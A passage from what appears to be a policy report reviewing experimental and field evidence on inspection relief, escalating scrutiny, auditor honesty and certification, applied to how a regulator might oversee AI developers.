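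The versions of Harrington's scheme that use the fewest inspections leave a firm in the strict group only just better off if it complies. A firm that never makes mistakes will comply, but according to Cason and Gangadharan, a firm that makes mistakes as their students did would comply only about half the time. The regulator would have to make compliance clearly worthwhile, with more inspections, higher fines or easier release from the strict group, and would lose some of the theoretical saving in inspections.

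### Other ways of choosing whom to audit

Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, compared Harrington's scheme with purely random audits and with Friesen's design, in which firms enter the strict group by chance. They found a trade-off between high compliance and few inspections. According to Cason and Gangadharan, Friesen's design needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's scheme did well on compliance per inspection. Students in the 2004 experiment complied 12 percent of the time in the lenient group and 75 percent in the strict group, close to the 11 and 63 percent at Purdue in the most similar version of the game. Clark and his co-authors labelled the choices "Option A" and "Option B" instead of "comply" and "violate", so the moral connotations of the words seem to matter little.

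Under both schemes, a failed inspection changes only how the regulator treats the firm from then on. A 1993 experiment by Alm, Cronshaw and McKee, which Cason and Gangadharan describe, compared this kind of rule with one under which a failed audit also exposed people's earlier reports. People complied more when their earlier reports could be exposed. Under the other rule, they could cheat until an auditor caught them and then report honestly for the two periods in which they knew they would be audited. Environmental regulators can seldom audit past conduct because they cannot measure last year's smoke. An AI developer's test results, training logs and old model versions can survive for years, so auditors could re-examine some of its past conduct if the law required it to keep them.

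A regulator can also make firms compete to avoid inspection. *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants chose how much to produce and how much of it to report. The regulator either inspected firms at random or was more likely to inspect a firm the more it appeared to have under-reported. In theory, the competition makes reports more honest but leaves output unchanged. *Regulatory Enforcement with Competitive Endogenous Audit Mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) found that participants reported more honestly under this kind of competition than under random audits. Such competition might therefore lead AI developers to report dangerous test results more honestly without making any model safer, unless someone acts on the reports.

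Inspection relief is a reward, but most experiments on audits test only punishments. Henderson's *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* reports an online experiment in which auditors could reward people for honesty. A small chance of a large reward reduced cheating when combined with punishments, but small rewards had no effect or made cheating worse. Companies may respond differently from individuals online, but the result suggests that a trivial benefit, such as one day less of an auditor's time, may not change how a firm works.

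The participants in all these laboratory experiments had very little money at stake. At Purdue, 1,500 experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so the heaviest fine cost a student 20 cents. In the case with a 22 percent violation rate, the best strategy was worth only about 8 cents more than the next best. People might make fewer mistakes with more money at stake. Companies also make decisions differently from students, since a manager may have to persuade engineers, lawyers and a board.

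The laboratory experiments leave out two other difficulties that matter more for AI. Symbolic adoption cannot happen, because a student who clicks "comply" has complied, and the inspections are never wrong. Cason and Gangadharan mention a model by Greenberg that adds a third group, for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. The threat of being placed in it greatly reduces violations, but if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up there and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period. Tests of AI developers will sometimes be wrong, so their regulator should leave every developer a way back to lighter scrutiny.

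### OSHA's inspection lottery

Inspectors go where they expect trouble, so researchers comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces often match similar ones, or use regression, to make the comparison fairer. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such corrections can still give highly inaccurate results. Choosing which workplaces to inspect by lottery avoids this problem.

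OSHA held such a lottery for years, mainly because it was short of staff. As Johnson and colleagues describe, its Site-Specific Targeting programme surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces a year. OSHA put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. For every 100 full-time workers, workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer, compared with 2.3 across the private sector. An area office that could not visit its whole list entered the number of inspections it could manage, and OSHA's software drew that many workplaces at random.

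An inspector then arrived unannounced, walked through the site looking for hazards and discussed them with the managers. Any violations usually led to a fine a few weeks later. Johnson and colleagues followed about 16,000 cases from the lists of 2001 to 2010 and compared the workplaces that the software had drawn with those it had not. Over five years, the workplaces drawn had about 3.5 percent fewer serious injuries, defined as those that kept someone off work.

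That comparison understates the effect of an actual visit. By the end of the period, inspectors had visited only 78 percent of the workplaces in the first group, and 28 percent of those in the second. After adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries, a 9 percent reduction.

The estimated 3.5 percent difference is only about twice its standard error, so it barely passes the usual test of statistical significance. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports a weaker result in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. In the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries, a 4 percent reduction, with a 7 percent probability of seeing a difference that large by chance. Arnold Ventures calls this "highly suggestive but not yet strong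 evidence". This estimate covers one year less than the later one and does not correct for inspections in the comparison group, so it is probably too low.

Inspections look worthwhile on either estimate of the injuries they prevent. Conversable Economist quotes the researchers' calculation that each inspection has a social benefit of about $125,000, roughly 35 times what it costs OSHA. If each inspection prevents 0.8 serious injuries instead of 2.4, and each injury costs about $53,500, as the researchers estimate, the benefit would be about $43,000, still about 12 times OSHA's cost. Neither calculation subtracts what employers spend on correcting hazards.

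Employers reported the injuries themselves, so a visit might have changed their reporting rather than the number of injuries. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without any employer that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping. The effect rose slightly, from 3.5 to 4 percent.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012), an earlier California study by the same team, had similar results. It compared 409 workplaces that the state had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not selected. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the team had found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the employers' survival. On this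 evidence, a regulator can't assume that skipping an inspection protects a firm from serious economic damage.

Cave, Dieterle and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of OSHA’s SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design*, report less encouraging results from a trial of 2,520 workplaces, which received either a letter warning them about their high injury rates, a letter and an inspection, or neither. Neither the trial nor a separate comparison of 7,045 workplaces on either side of an injury-rate threshold showed a significant effect on injuries or later violations. In the final report on both studies, *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program*, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) caution that the enforcement may still have helped, though any benefit was probably within the studies’ margins of error. The trial had little chance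 of finding an effect that Johnson and colleagues could barely detect with six times as many cases. The threshold comparison had more statistical power, so its null result is harder to dismiss. Inspections probably do prevent injuries at dangerous workplaces, but nobody knows the size of the effect precisely.

These results also give a rough idea of how many injuries relief from inspection would allow. Suppose that a visit prevents 9 percent of serious injuries at any workplace. If OSHA skipped a workplace that expects five serious injuries a year, about 2.3 more injuries would occur there over five years. At a workplace that expects one a year, the increase would be less than half an injury. Relief therefore does more harm when it goes to firms that only look safe than when it goes to firms that are safe.

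### A threat that employers did not know about

If employers respond to the threat of inspection as Harrington's firms do, some should have become more careful just because they were on OSHA's list. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing workplaces just above the injury-rate cutoff for a list with workplaces just below it. Being above the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection in that year or the next by about 31 percentage points. To separate the effect of the threat from that of the visit, they looked only at workplaces that the lottery had not selected. Those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below it. Employers also had not understated their injury rates to stay below the cutoff.

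Employers had no good way to know about the threat, so this result is weak evidence against leverage. They learned that they were on the list only when an OSHA inspector turned up. The cutoff changed from year to year and applied to injury rates from two years earlier. OSHA was practising risk-based inspection without the announcement that would have made it incentive-based. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a change of a few percent.

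In the trial that Cave and colleagues report, a warning letter without an inspection had no measurable effect. In a different study, which the U.S. Department of Labor (2015) calls preliminary, such letters raised requests for OSHA's safety consultations by about a fifth, a difference statistically significant only at the 90 percent level. Employers who ask for advice may then adopt better practices, but the study did not yet cover whether injuries fell.

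### Choosing workplaces by prediction

The lottery also let Johnson and colleagues estimate how many injuries OSHA would have prevented by inspecting a different list of workplaces. They trained two models on half of the lottery cases. One predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and the other predicted how many an inspection would prevent. They then used each model to pick inspection targets from the other half. Because OSHA had drawn some of those workplaces by lot and passed over others, they could compare the two groups to measure the effect of inspections there. They repeated this with 250 different splits of the data.

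Either model would have roughly doubled the number of injuries prevented. One might expect the second to do much better, since it aims directly at what OSHA wants. The two performed about equally well because of a simple relationship:

injuries prevented = expected injuries × percentage reduction from a visit

If a visit cuts serious injuries by 9 percent at every workplace, it prevents nine at a workplace that would have had 100 and 1.8 at one that would have had 20. Ranking workplaces by expected injuries then gives the same order as ranking them by injuries prevented. The order changes only if some workplaces respond far more strongly than others. Here, a visit would have to cut injuries at the second workplace by 45 percent to prevent as many as a visit to the first.

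Expected injuries are also easier to predict. The first model explained about 70 percent of the variation in injuries at workplaces outside its training data. The second model's predictions were harder to make because a workplace's injuries can be observed either with an inspection or without one, so researchers never observe how many injuries an inspection prevented there. When the researchers tested the models on the 2007 to 2010 lists, inspections prevented somewhat more injuries at the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries than at those with the highest predicted benefit, but the difference was within the margin of error.

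Part of the improvement probably came from using injury counts instead of rates. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, which puts a plant with 100 workers and 12 injuries ahead of one with 1,000 workers and 80 injuries. A 9 percent reduction would prevent about one injury at the first and seven at the second. Ranking by the number of injuries favours large workplaces, which may also take longer to inspect. The researchers held the number of inspections constant, not the hours spent on them.

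The estimated gain has changed with the methods. In a 2017 version of the study, Johnson and colleagues estimated that 66 percent more injuries would be prevented. By 2019, using other machine-learning techniques, they estimated more than twice as many. In the published paper, they estimate up to twice as many, which they calculate would mean as many as 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade.

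All these figures assume that employers would behave as before under the new rules, which was plausible for a secret list. If OSHA announced that fewer recorded injuries would mean fewer inspections, employers would have a reason to leave injuries out of their records, and the models would be trained on worse data. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that a hard-to-explain system raises fairness and transparency problems. Conversable Economist prefers a simple rule that captures most of the gain, and would keep some randomness so that no firm feels entirely safe from inspection.

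OSHA's newer criteria are still simple. According to Carrier Management (2025), it now selects workplaces for high injury rates in 2023, for rates that rose over three years to at least twice the private-sector average, and for failing to submit their figures. It also selects some workplaces with rates far below their industry's average, where a visit is a good way to check whether the reported figures are accurate.

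There are too few frontier developers for a regulator to train such models on, but the relationship behind them still holds. The next audit should go to the developer that could do the most harm, unless auditors could change very little there or much more at another developer.

### Auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

Unlike the American experiments, two experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat allowed for the possibility that inspectors were dishonest. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, as AI developers usually do with outside evaluators.

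*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change how auditors were assigned and paid at about half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

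Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

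Under the old system, more than half of any inspection relief promised to plants with clean audits would have gone to plants that broke the limit. Out of every 100 plants, auditors would have declared 93 clean, and at least 52 of those would have been violators, even if the other seven were all violators too. The reform shows that better incentives for auditors can largely fix this. Because it changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, we can't tell which change had the largest effect. Rewarding accuracy did require repeat measurements, since the regulator needed correct readings to compare with the auditors' reports.

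The second experiment dealt with the regulator's own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the additional visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits they chose themselves.

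The researchers built a model of the regulator's decisions and fitted it to the results of the experiment, to separate the value of more visits from the value of choosing them well. In the model, half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while the plants the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Visits the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The threefold figure depends on the model, but the experiment itself provides evidence that the inspectors knew something about where to look.

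The evidence from the two field settings seems to conflict on inspectors' discretion. In the United States, a mechanical list based on old injury rates could have been twice as effective with a better formula, while in Gujarat the inspectors' own judgement was clearly better than chance. Both settings show that choosing the right sites can matter more than adding visits. This is a problem for inspection relief, which limits the regulator's choice in advance. If a regulator has promised a developer only one audit every two years, its staff may have to ignore a well-founded suspicion in the meantime. The regulator could avoid this by promising fewer routine audits while keeping the right to investigate for cause.

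### The trial that is missing

None of these field experiments randomised an offer of fewer inspections to firms that adopted safety practices. OSHA and California randomised inspections, and a later OSHA trial also randomised warning letters. The Gujarat experiments changed how auditors worked and how often inspectors came. Together, the experiments provide good evidence about the effects of inspections and honest auditors, but almost none about whether firms would adopt better practices to avoid inspections. The closest work on such an offer is still the theoretical model by Coria and Villegas-Palacio, in which firms that adopt cleaner technology may commit more violations once the regulator monitors them less.

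A regulator with thousands of workplaces could run the missing trial. It would offer relief to a random half of the eligible firms if an outside checker confirmed that they had adopted certain practices. The same checker would measure adoption in the other half, to show how many firms adopted the practices because of the offer. The researchers would then compare injuries at all the firms that got the offer, including those that declined it, with injuries at the firms that didn't, because the firms that accept may already have been safer.

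The regulator would also have to keep making surprise visits at the same rate to the firms that had earned relief and to a sample of the others. Otherwise it would record fewer violations among the firms with relief simply because inspectors had not looked for them.

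## What enforcement records show about deterrence and the spread of practices

Until a regulator runs that trial, the best evidence on how firms respond to escalating scrutiny comes from enforcement records. These records show both how regulators treated each plant and how the plant behaved, but regulators did not assign the inspections and fines at random.

### Why inspected firms look worse

Suppose an inspector visits only the mills she trusts least, and her visits cut the share of months in which those mills violate their permits from 20 percent to 15 percent. The mills she doesn't visit violate theirs in 5 percent of months throughout. Comparing the two groups after her visits would show a violation rate three times as high at the inspected mills, even though the visits reduced violations there by a quarter.

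Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied water pollution from 217 American pulp and paper mills. In a simple regression, mills that had received more inspections over the past year were significantly more likely to violate their permits. After they corrected for regulators inspecting likely violators more often, more inspections were associated with fewer violations.

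They made two corrections. First, they controlled for each mill's average inspection rate over the whole period, so that a permanently troublesome mill was in effect compared with itself at other times. An inspector might still have visited because she suspected a problem that month. Second, therefore, they predicted each mill's inspections from how often the same authority was inspecting other mills, which depends more on the authority's staff and budget than on the mill.

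Records also leave out violations that nobody found. Water pollution is convenient to study because large American plants must measure their own discharges and report them every month, whether or not an inspector comes. Employees who falsify the reports can go to prison. Shimshack and Ward looked for signs of lying by checking whether mills reported more pollution in months when an inspector was there, and found no significant difference. But a mill that lied could still have passed this test by cleaning up for the visit, since inspectors had to discuss their plans with its managers beforehand.

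Helland (1998), in *The Enforcement Of Pollution Control Laws*, also studied paper mills, estimating violations and inspections together. He found that regulators target mills roughly as Harrington's model describes, but that the penalty period of extra attention after a violation lasts only one quarter. This is a milder threat than Harrington's strict group, where a firm stays until it passes an inspection. Inspections also depended on the surrounding community's economic situation, which Helland takes as a sign that targeting lets interest groups influence enforcement. A regulator with discretion over relief for AI developers could face the same pressure, because a large developer matters to the local economy whatever its safety record.

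Helland also found that mills reported more of their own violations after an inspector caught them in one. He interprets this as an attempt to show that they were willing to cooperate. Laplante and Rilstone (1996) found that inspections at paper mills in Quebec also led to more frequent self-reporting, and that both inspections and the threat of them reduced pollution. Inspections and self-reports may therefore work better together than as substitutes.

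### Fines that other firms notice

Regulators in Shimshack and Ward's sample recorded 423 violations between 1988 and 1996 and imposed only 24 fines for them, averaging $48,000. In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the whole state, even though such rare penalties should hardly matter under the basic deterrence rule. The effect shrank to a little over a quarter in the second year.

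Almost all of this was general deterrence. Mills that were not fined reduced their violations by about 63 percent after a neighbouring mill was fined, and adding the extra effect on the fined mill raised the total to just 67 percent. In a state with ten mills, each violating in 2 percent of months, the expected total would be 2.4 violations a year. A single fine would prevent about 1.6 of them, mostly at mills that had not been fined. OSHA's inspection lottery could not detect such an effect.

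Shimshack and Ward attribute the result to managers' uncertainty about how tough their regulator is. Managers learn from how it treats other mills and give the most weight to recent cases. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on any mill. An additional inspection reduced violations at the inspected mill for about a year, but by much less than an additional fine did.

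The estimate rests on few events, since only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any fines for these violations. If a state tightened its supervision in other ways at the same time as it fined a mill, the estimate would attribute the whole change to the fine. Shimshack and Ward controlled for lasting differences between states, national trends and some local economic conditions, but they couldn't rule out every such coincidence. The effect is still visible in a simple comparison, as violation rates were 62 percent lower in years following a fine than in other years.

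If a regulator's reputation for punishing violations deters firms, it can visit some of them less often, provided it visibly punishes the violations it does find. A new regulator of AI developers would have no reputation at first, and the few firms it oversaw would study its early decisions closely. If it responded to the first serious breach with only a warning letter, they would learn to expect leniency.

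### Escalating scrutiny under the Clean Air Act

The largest study of escalation concerns American air pollution. Under the rules of the time, a plant was in compliance, a regular violator, or a "high priority violator", the EPA's label for serious or repeated violations. The study's working paper, by Blundell and colleagues, describes a Texas oil refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011, after a worker closed a valve that should have stayed open and benzene leaked out. In 2012, the refinery had a small release like its earlier ones, and the regulator doubled the fine because of the label. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control and returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013. A plant could lose the label only by resolving all its outstanding violations, including minor ones.

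The working paper uses records of about 108,000 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013. Scrutiny rose steeply with a plant's status:

| Status in the previous quarter | Chance of an inspection in a quarter | Average fine per quarter | Chance of a new violation in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

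These figures can't show whether the scrutiny worked, because the worst plants received most of it. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which a plant with unresolved violations chooses each quarter between investing in pollution control and waiting. Investing costs money now but makes a return to compliance more likely, while waiting exposes the plant to more inspections, fines and time under the label. Regulators in different regions treated similar plants differently, so the researchers could use how soon plants invested to estimate how much weight they gave each burden.

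When the model assumes that all plants have the same costs, an investment is as bad for a plant as a fine of about $480,000, a quarter labeled a high priority violator as bad as a fine of $10,900, and an inspection as bad as a fine of $8,200. The inspection estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If it is taken at face value, inspections make up about an eighth of the burden of being a high priority violator. Such a plant gets about 0.31 more inspections a quarter than a plant in compliance, which is as bad as a fine of about $2,600. Its fines are about $8,000 higher, and the label itself adds the $10,900.

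When Blundell and colleagues let costs differ between plants, they found that the largest group, 44 percent of plants, disliked an inspection as much as a $37,400 fine. The second-largest group, 17 percent, seemed to benefit from inspections, so offering these plants fewer of them would give them no reason to change anything.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in the published version of *Escalation of Scrutiny*, use their fitted model to estimate that damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent if the regulator stopped escalating penalties but total fines stayed the same. To keep pollution constant without escalation, the regulator would have to collect 519 percent more in fines. Escalation keeps total fines lower because plants that can fix their problems cheaply do so while penalties are still low, and the regulator can reserve high penalties for plants that hold out. If it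 spread the same total evenly over all violators, the fines would be too small to make the reluctant plants comply.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because the 164 percent figure depends on those differences between plants. In the working paper, the corresponding increase is 167 percent, but it is only about 21 percent if all plants have the same costs. Even with differing costs, the estimate is imprecise. In the model, 30 percent of plants end up as high priority violators without escalation, compared with 1.3 percent in the baseline, and the standard error on the 30 percent is 12 percentage points.

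The hypothetical reform removed the escalation of fines and the cost of the label, but plants with bad records still got more inspections. The study therefore supports escalating penalties, but provides little evidence on whether escalating inspections alone would have the same effect.

It can't show whether the threat of escalation keeps compliant plants careful, either. In the model, violations happen by chance, and only plants already in violation decide whether to invest. The researchers made this choice because plants that invested while in compliance were more likely to violate soon afterwards, which suggests that they were expanding production rather than preventing pollution. But an inspection relief scheme depends above all on what firms in good standing do to stay there.

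Steeper escalation would bring little further benefit. Doubling the fines for high priority violators would cut pollution damage by less than 3 percent, according to the working paper. If regulators could impose fines at no cost to themselves, charging violators for the damage their pollution causes would reduce that damage by 13 percent. But average fines would be about 180 times higher, and few regulators could collect them.

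### The cost of threatening frequent violators

Fines are hard for regulators to impose because staff have to prepare the case, firms negotiate and appeal, and politicians complain on behalf of employers. *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) includes these burdens in a simple model and reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict the case for escalation. In its data, an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at firms that seldom violate as when they aim it at frequent violators.

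If *P* is the expected fine for a violation, *V* the number of violations that a firm commits at that fine, and *c* the regulator's cost of imposing each dollar of fines, then the cost of maintaining the threat is

*c* × *P* × *V*

A regulator uses enforcement resources on a threat only when it has to carry it out. It can therefore maintain a high *P* with very little enforcement against a firm that rarely violates, but the same threat against a firm that violates every few months requires it to bring cases repeatedly.

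Shimshack and Ward tested the model on 1,001 large industrial plants that discharge wastewater, using reports from 2000 to 2006. About a fifth of the plants had significant violations in at least four months, and they counted these as frequent violators. Fines per violation were about six times as high for these plants as for other plants, although both groups exceeded the limits for two common pollutants by similar amounts when they violated them.

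To estimate how plants respond to the threat of a fine, they predicted each plant's expected fine from how heavily its state had fined other plants in the previous year, again without using the plant's own treatment. The first two rows below come from their estimates, and the rest follow by arithmetic for a regulator that raises the expected fine by $100 per violation.

| | Frequent violators | Infrequent violators |
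|---|---|---|
| Violations per 100 plants in a month | 13.1 | 0.41 |
| Average fine per violation, including violations never fined | $3,076 | $498 |
| Violations prevented per 100 plants in a month | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| Extra fines to impose per 100 plants in a month | $1,190 | $35 |
| Extra fines for each violation prevented | about $32,000 | about $3,000 |

Frequent violators respond about three times as strongly to the higher threat, but threatening them also requires more than thirty times as much in fines, which outweighs the stronger response. A regulator that looked only at the response would miss this and concentrate on frequent violators.

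This evidence weakens the case for schemes that forgive first offences, as Harrington's original model does. Shimshack and Ward cite a 2010 proposal by the inspector general of the US Department of Commerce to stop penalising first-time and infrequent violators of fishing rules. A regulator that did so would give up the deterrence that takes the least effort to achieve. Shimshack and Ward argue that, at current levels, moving some enforcement effort from frequent to infrequent violators would reduce the total number of violations. They do not argue that infrequent violators should be penalised as heavily as frequent ones.

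The conflict with Blundell and colleagues is smaller than it appears. Shimshack and Ward examine the effect of a small change to a system that already punishes frequent violators heavily. Blundell and colleagues examine the effect of removing escalation, and they too find little benefit in making it steeper. Both results fit a system in which escalation is valuable and regulators have already taken it about as far as is useful.

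Each model is also built in a way that favours its own conclusion. Shimshack and Ward treat plants as frequent or infrequent violators by nature, so no plant in their model behaves well to stay out of the harsher group, and enforcement leverage can't arise. Their result held when they let plants change groups based on the past year's record, but that check tested how plants respond to fines, not whether the prospect of changing groups affects them. Blundell and colleagues include the prospect of leaving the harsh group, but their model has no prevention, so it omits the effort to avoid entering that group. They also measure the damage from pollution, whereas Shimshack and Ward count violations.

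A regulator could inspect a firm with a clean record less often and still punish any violation in full, which it would seldom have to do. This works for waste water because monthly reports reveal most violations without a visit. Where inspections are the main way of finding violations, the threat of punishment weakens as visits become rarer. An AI regulator that wanted to inspect careful developers less often would need some other source of information, such as mandatory incident reports with personal liability for falsifying them.

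### Whether adopters get fewer inspections

Enforcement records also show whether regulators already reward good practices with less scrutiny. The EPA's 1995 Audit Policy encourages firms to find, disclose and correct their own violations. A fine normally has one part that reflects the gravity of the violation and another that takes back what the firm gained by it. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) explains that the policy removes the gravity part for firms that meet its conditions but leaves the other, so that no firm profits by violating first and confessing later. The firm must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it and before learning of an inspection, and must normally correct it within 60 days.

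The EPA also refused to promise fewer inspections, saying that such a commitment would be "fraught with legal and policy obstacles" (quoted in Stafford 2007, *Should You Turn Yourself In?*). But its website suggested that disclosure could make formal investigations unnecessary, so Stafford examined whether facilities that disclosed a violation in 2001 were less likely to be inspected in 2002. Her data covered about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste, of which only 325 had disclosed anything.

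Stafford's study also faces a selection problem. A facility that expects an inspector has the most reason to disclose, so disclosers might get more inspections even if regulators reward them. Stafford estimated the decision to disclose and the decision to inspect together. To separate them, she used laws in some states that protected disclosers from civil penalties. Such a law makes disclosure more attractive but gives an inspector no reason to visit or stay away.

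She found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected the next year. Those with good compliance records benefited less than those with poor records, which fits her theoretical model. Facilities that were inspected often were also more likely to disclose. They may have been hoping for fewer inspections, or have expected an inspector to find the violation anyway.

Stafford reports that Pfaff and Sanchirico examined cases from 1994 to 1999 and found that over 90 percent of the violations firms disclosed concerned reporting and record-keeping. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that some firms may have disclosed minor violations as "red herrings" to keep inspectors away from worse ones. Paperwork errors may also be the easiest for an internal audit to find, or the policy may be most generous to violations from which the firm gained little. Whichever explanation is right,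 an AI regulator that based relief on the number of disclosures would mostly receive trivial ones.

Few firms took up the offer. In the article that sets out her model, Stafford notes that about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities the EPA regulated disclosed a violation in 2005. She also cites her earlier comparison of hazardous waste violations before and after the federal policy began, which found no significant effect on overall compliance. Regulators evidently gave disclosers some relief, but an unadvertised reward that most facilities didn't need did little to spread self-policing. Almost 90 percent of the facilities in her 2007 study had not been inspected in five years.

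Other studies look at inspection relief for plants that reduce pollution more than the law requires. Decker (2005), in *Do Regulators Respond to Voluntary Pollution Control Efforts?*, found that plants that voluntarily cut their toxic releases later received fewer inspections. Maxwell and Decker (2006), in *Voluntary Environmental Investment and Responsive Regulation*, explain in theory why a regulator might do this without having promised to. If an investment makes compliance cheaper for a plant, the plant is less tempted to violate the rules, and the regulator can use its inspectors better elsewhere.

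The closest thing to evidence that the promise of fewer inspections attracts firms comes from the EPA's 33/50 programme, which began in 1991 and invited companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that participants received fewer inspections afterwards, that companies joined partly because they expected this, and that participation reduced pollution. The finding about why companies joined bears directly on whether the promise of fewer inspections spreads good practices, but the researchers inferred it from which companies joined because they could not observe what managers expected.

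The effect on pollution is also in dispute. Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and firms had to phase them out anyway. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, excluded these two, corrected for which plants had chosen to join, and found no reduction in emissions in several industries, including chemicals. Regulators may therefore have relaxed their scrutiny of some firms in return for cuts the law would have required anyway.

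### Selection and improvement

Firms that adopt a safety practice often have better records than firms that don't. This may be because safer firms are more likely to adopt the practice (selection), because the practice makes firms safer, or both. Suppose that certified factories have 4 injuries a year for every 100 workers and uncertified ones have 6. If the certified factories had 4.5 before certification and the others had 6 all along, selection accounts for 1.5 of the 2-injury difference and improvement for 0.5.

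A regulator that only needs to decide where to send inspectors can use the certificate even if certified factories are safer only because safer factories are the ones that get certified. But a regulator that offers relief to spread the practice needs the practice to make firms safer. If it doesn't, firms that join because of the offer get less scrutiny without becoming any safer.

Inspecting certified firms less often can also make certification a less reliable sign that a firm is careful. When a certificate brings no regulatory benefit, firms seek it because they or their customers care about safety. Once it brings fewer inspections, it also attracts firms that have something to hide. Evidence from before the benefit was introduced may therefore overstate how careful certificate holders would be after it.

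Several studies try to separate the two effects. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) studied firms that voluntarily reported their own violations and committed to self-policing. Like Stafford, they found that regulators then moved inspections elsewhere. They also found that the firms improved their compliance and environmental performance, and concluded that the relief was justified. This is the most encouraging result for inspection relief in the enforcement records, because the firms improved while being inspected less. However, they may already have decided to reform when they reported their violations, so the result does not show that fewer inspections caused the improvement.

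Management-system certificates are closer to what an AI developer might show a regulator. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's environmental effects. An outside auditor checks that the organisation has set goals, assigned responsibilities and reviewed its own progress, but the standard does not limit how much it may pollute. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They modelled both the decision to join ISO 14001 and its effects, and found that joining improved compliance with the law.

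OHSAS 18001 was a similar standard for safety at work, which ISO 45001 has since replaced. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records with injury data for American workplaces. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate, and that injuries fell further after they obtained it.

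These results suggest that certificates can contain real information. However, they all depend on statistical corrections for which companies join, and no correction can remove the effect of a cause that the data don't record. For example, if a company hires a new safety director who both applies for the certificate and fixes the machines, the certificate will appear to have reduced injuries. The studies also checked certificates against an independent measure of outcomes, either violations or injuries. No comparable count exists for severe harms from AI, so a regulator couldn't easily find out whether certified developers were safer.

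### Threats and willingness to comply

An announcement that bad conduct will bring more inspections is a threat, and threats may offend managers who would have obeyed anyway. Psychologists and economists call this crowding out, because an outside incentive displaces a person's own reasons for doing the right thing. Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, add it to the basic deterrence rule. Their manager gets a "warm glow" from complying, which fades as enforcement becomes stronger. If that glow is worth *Z* in money and the manager is indifferent to risk, the firm complies when

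*p* × *F* + *Z* ≥ *c*

If compliance costs a firm 10 and its manager gets a warm glow worth 11 from complying, the firm complies without any enforcement. If the regulator then introduces an expected fine of 3, the glow might fall to 5 because compliance no longer feels like the manager's own choice. The combined incentive is now 8, less than the cost of complying, so the firm violates. An expected fine of 12 would make the firm comply even if the glow vanished. In this example, weak enforcement produces less compliance than either no enforcement or strong enforcement.

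Earnhart and Friesen found that the effect of tougher enforcement on water pollution from 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001 depended on how strong enforcement already was. Where it was weak, as it was for some plants in the sample, a higher chance of punishment or a larger penalty was associated with more pollution. Where it was strong, both reduced pollution, and the chance of punishment had a larger effect than the size of the penalty.

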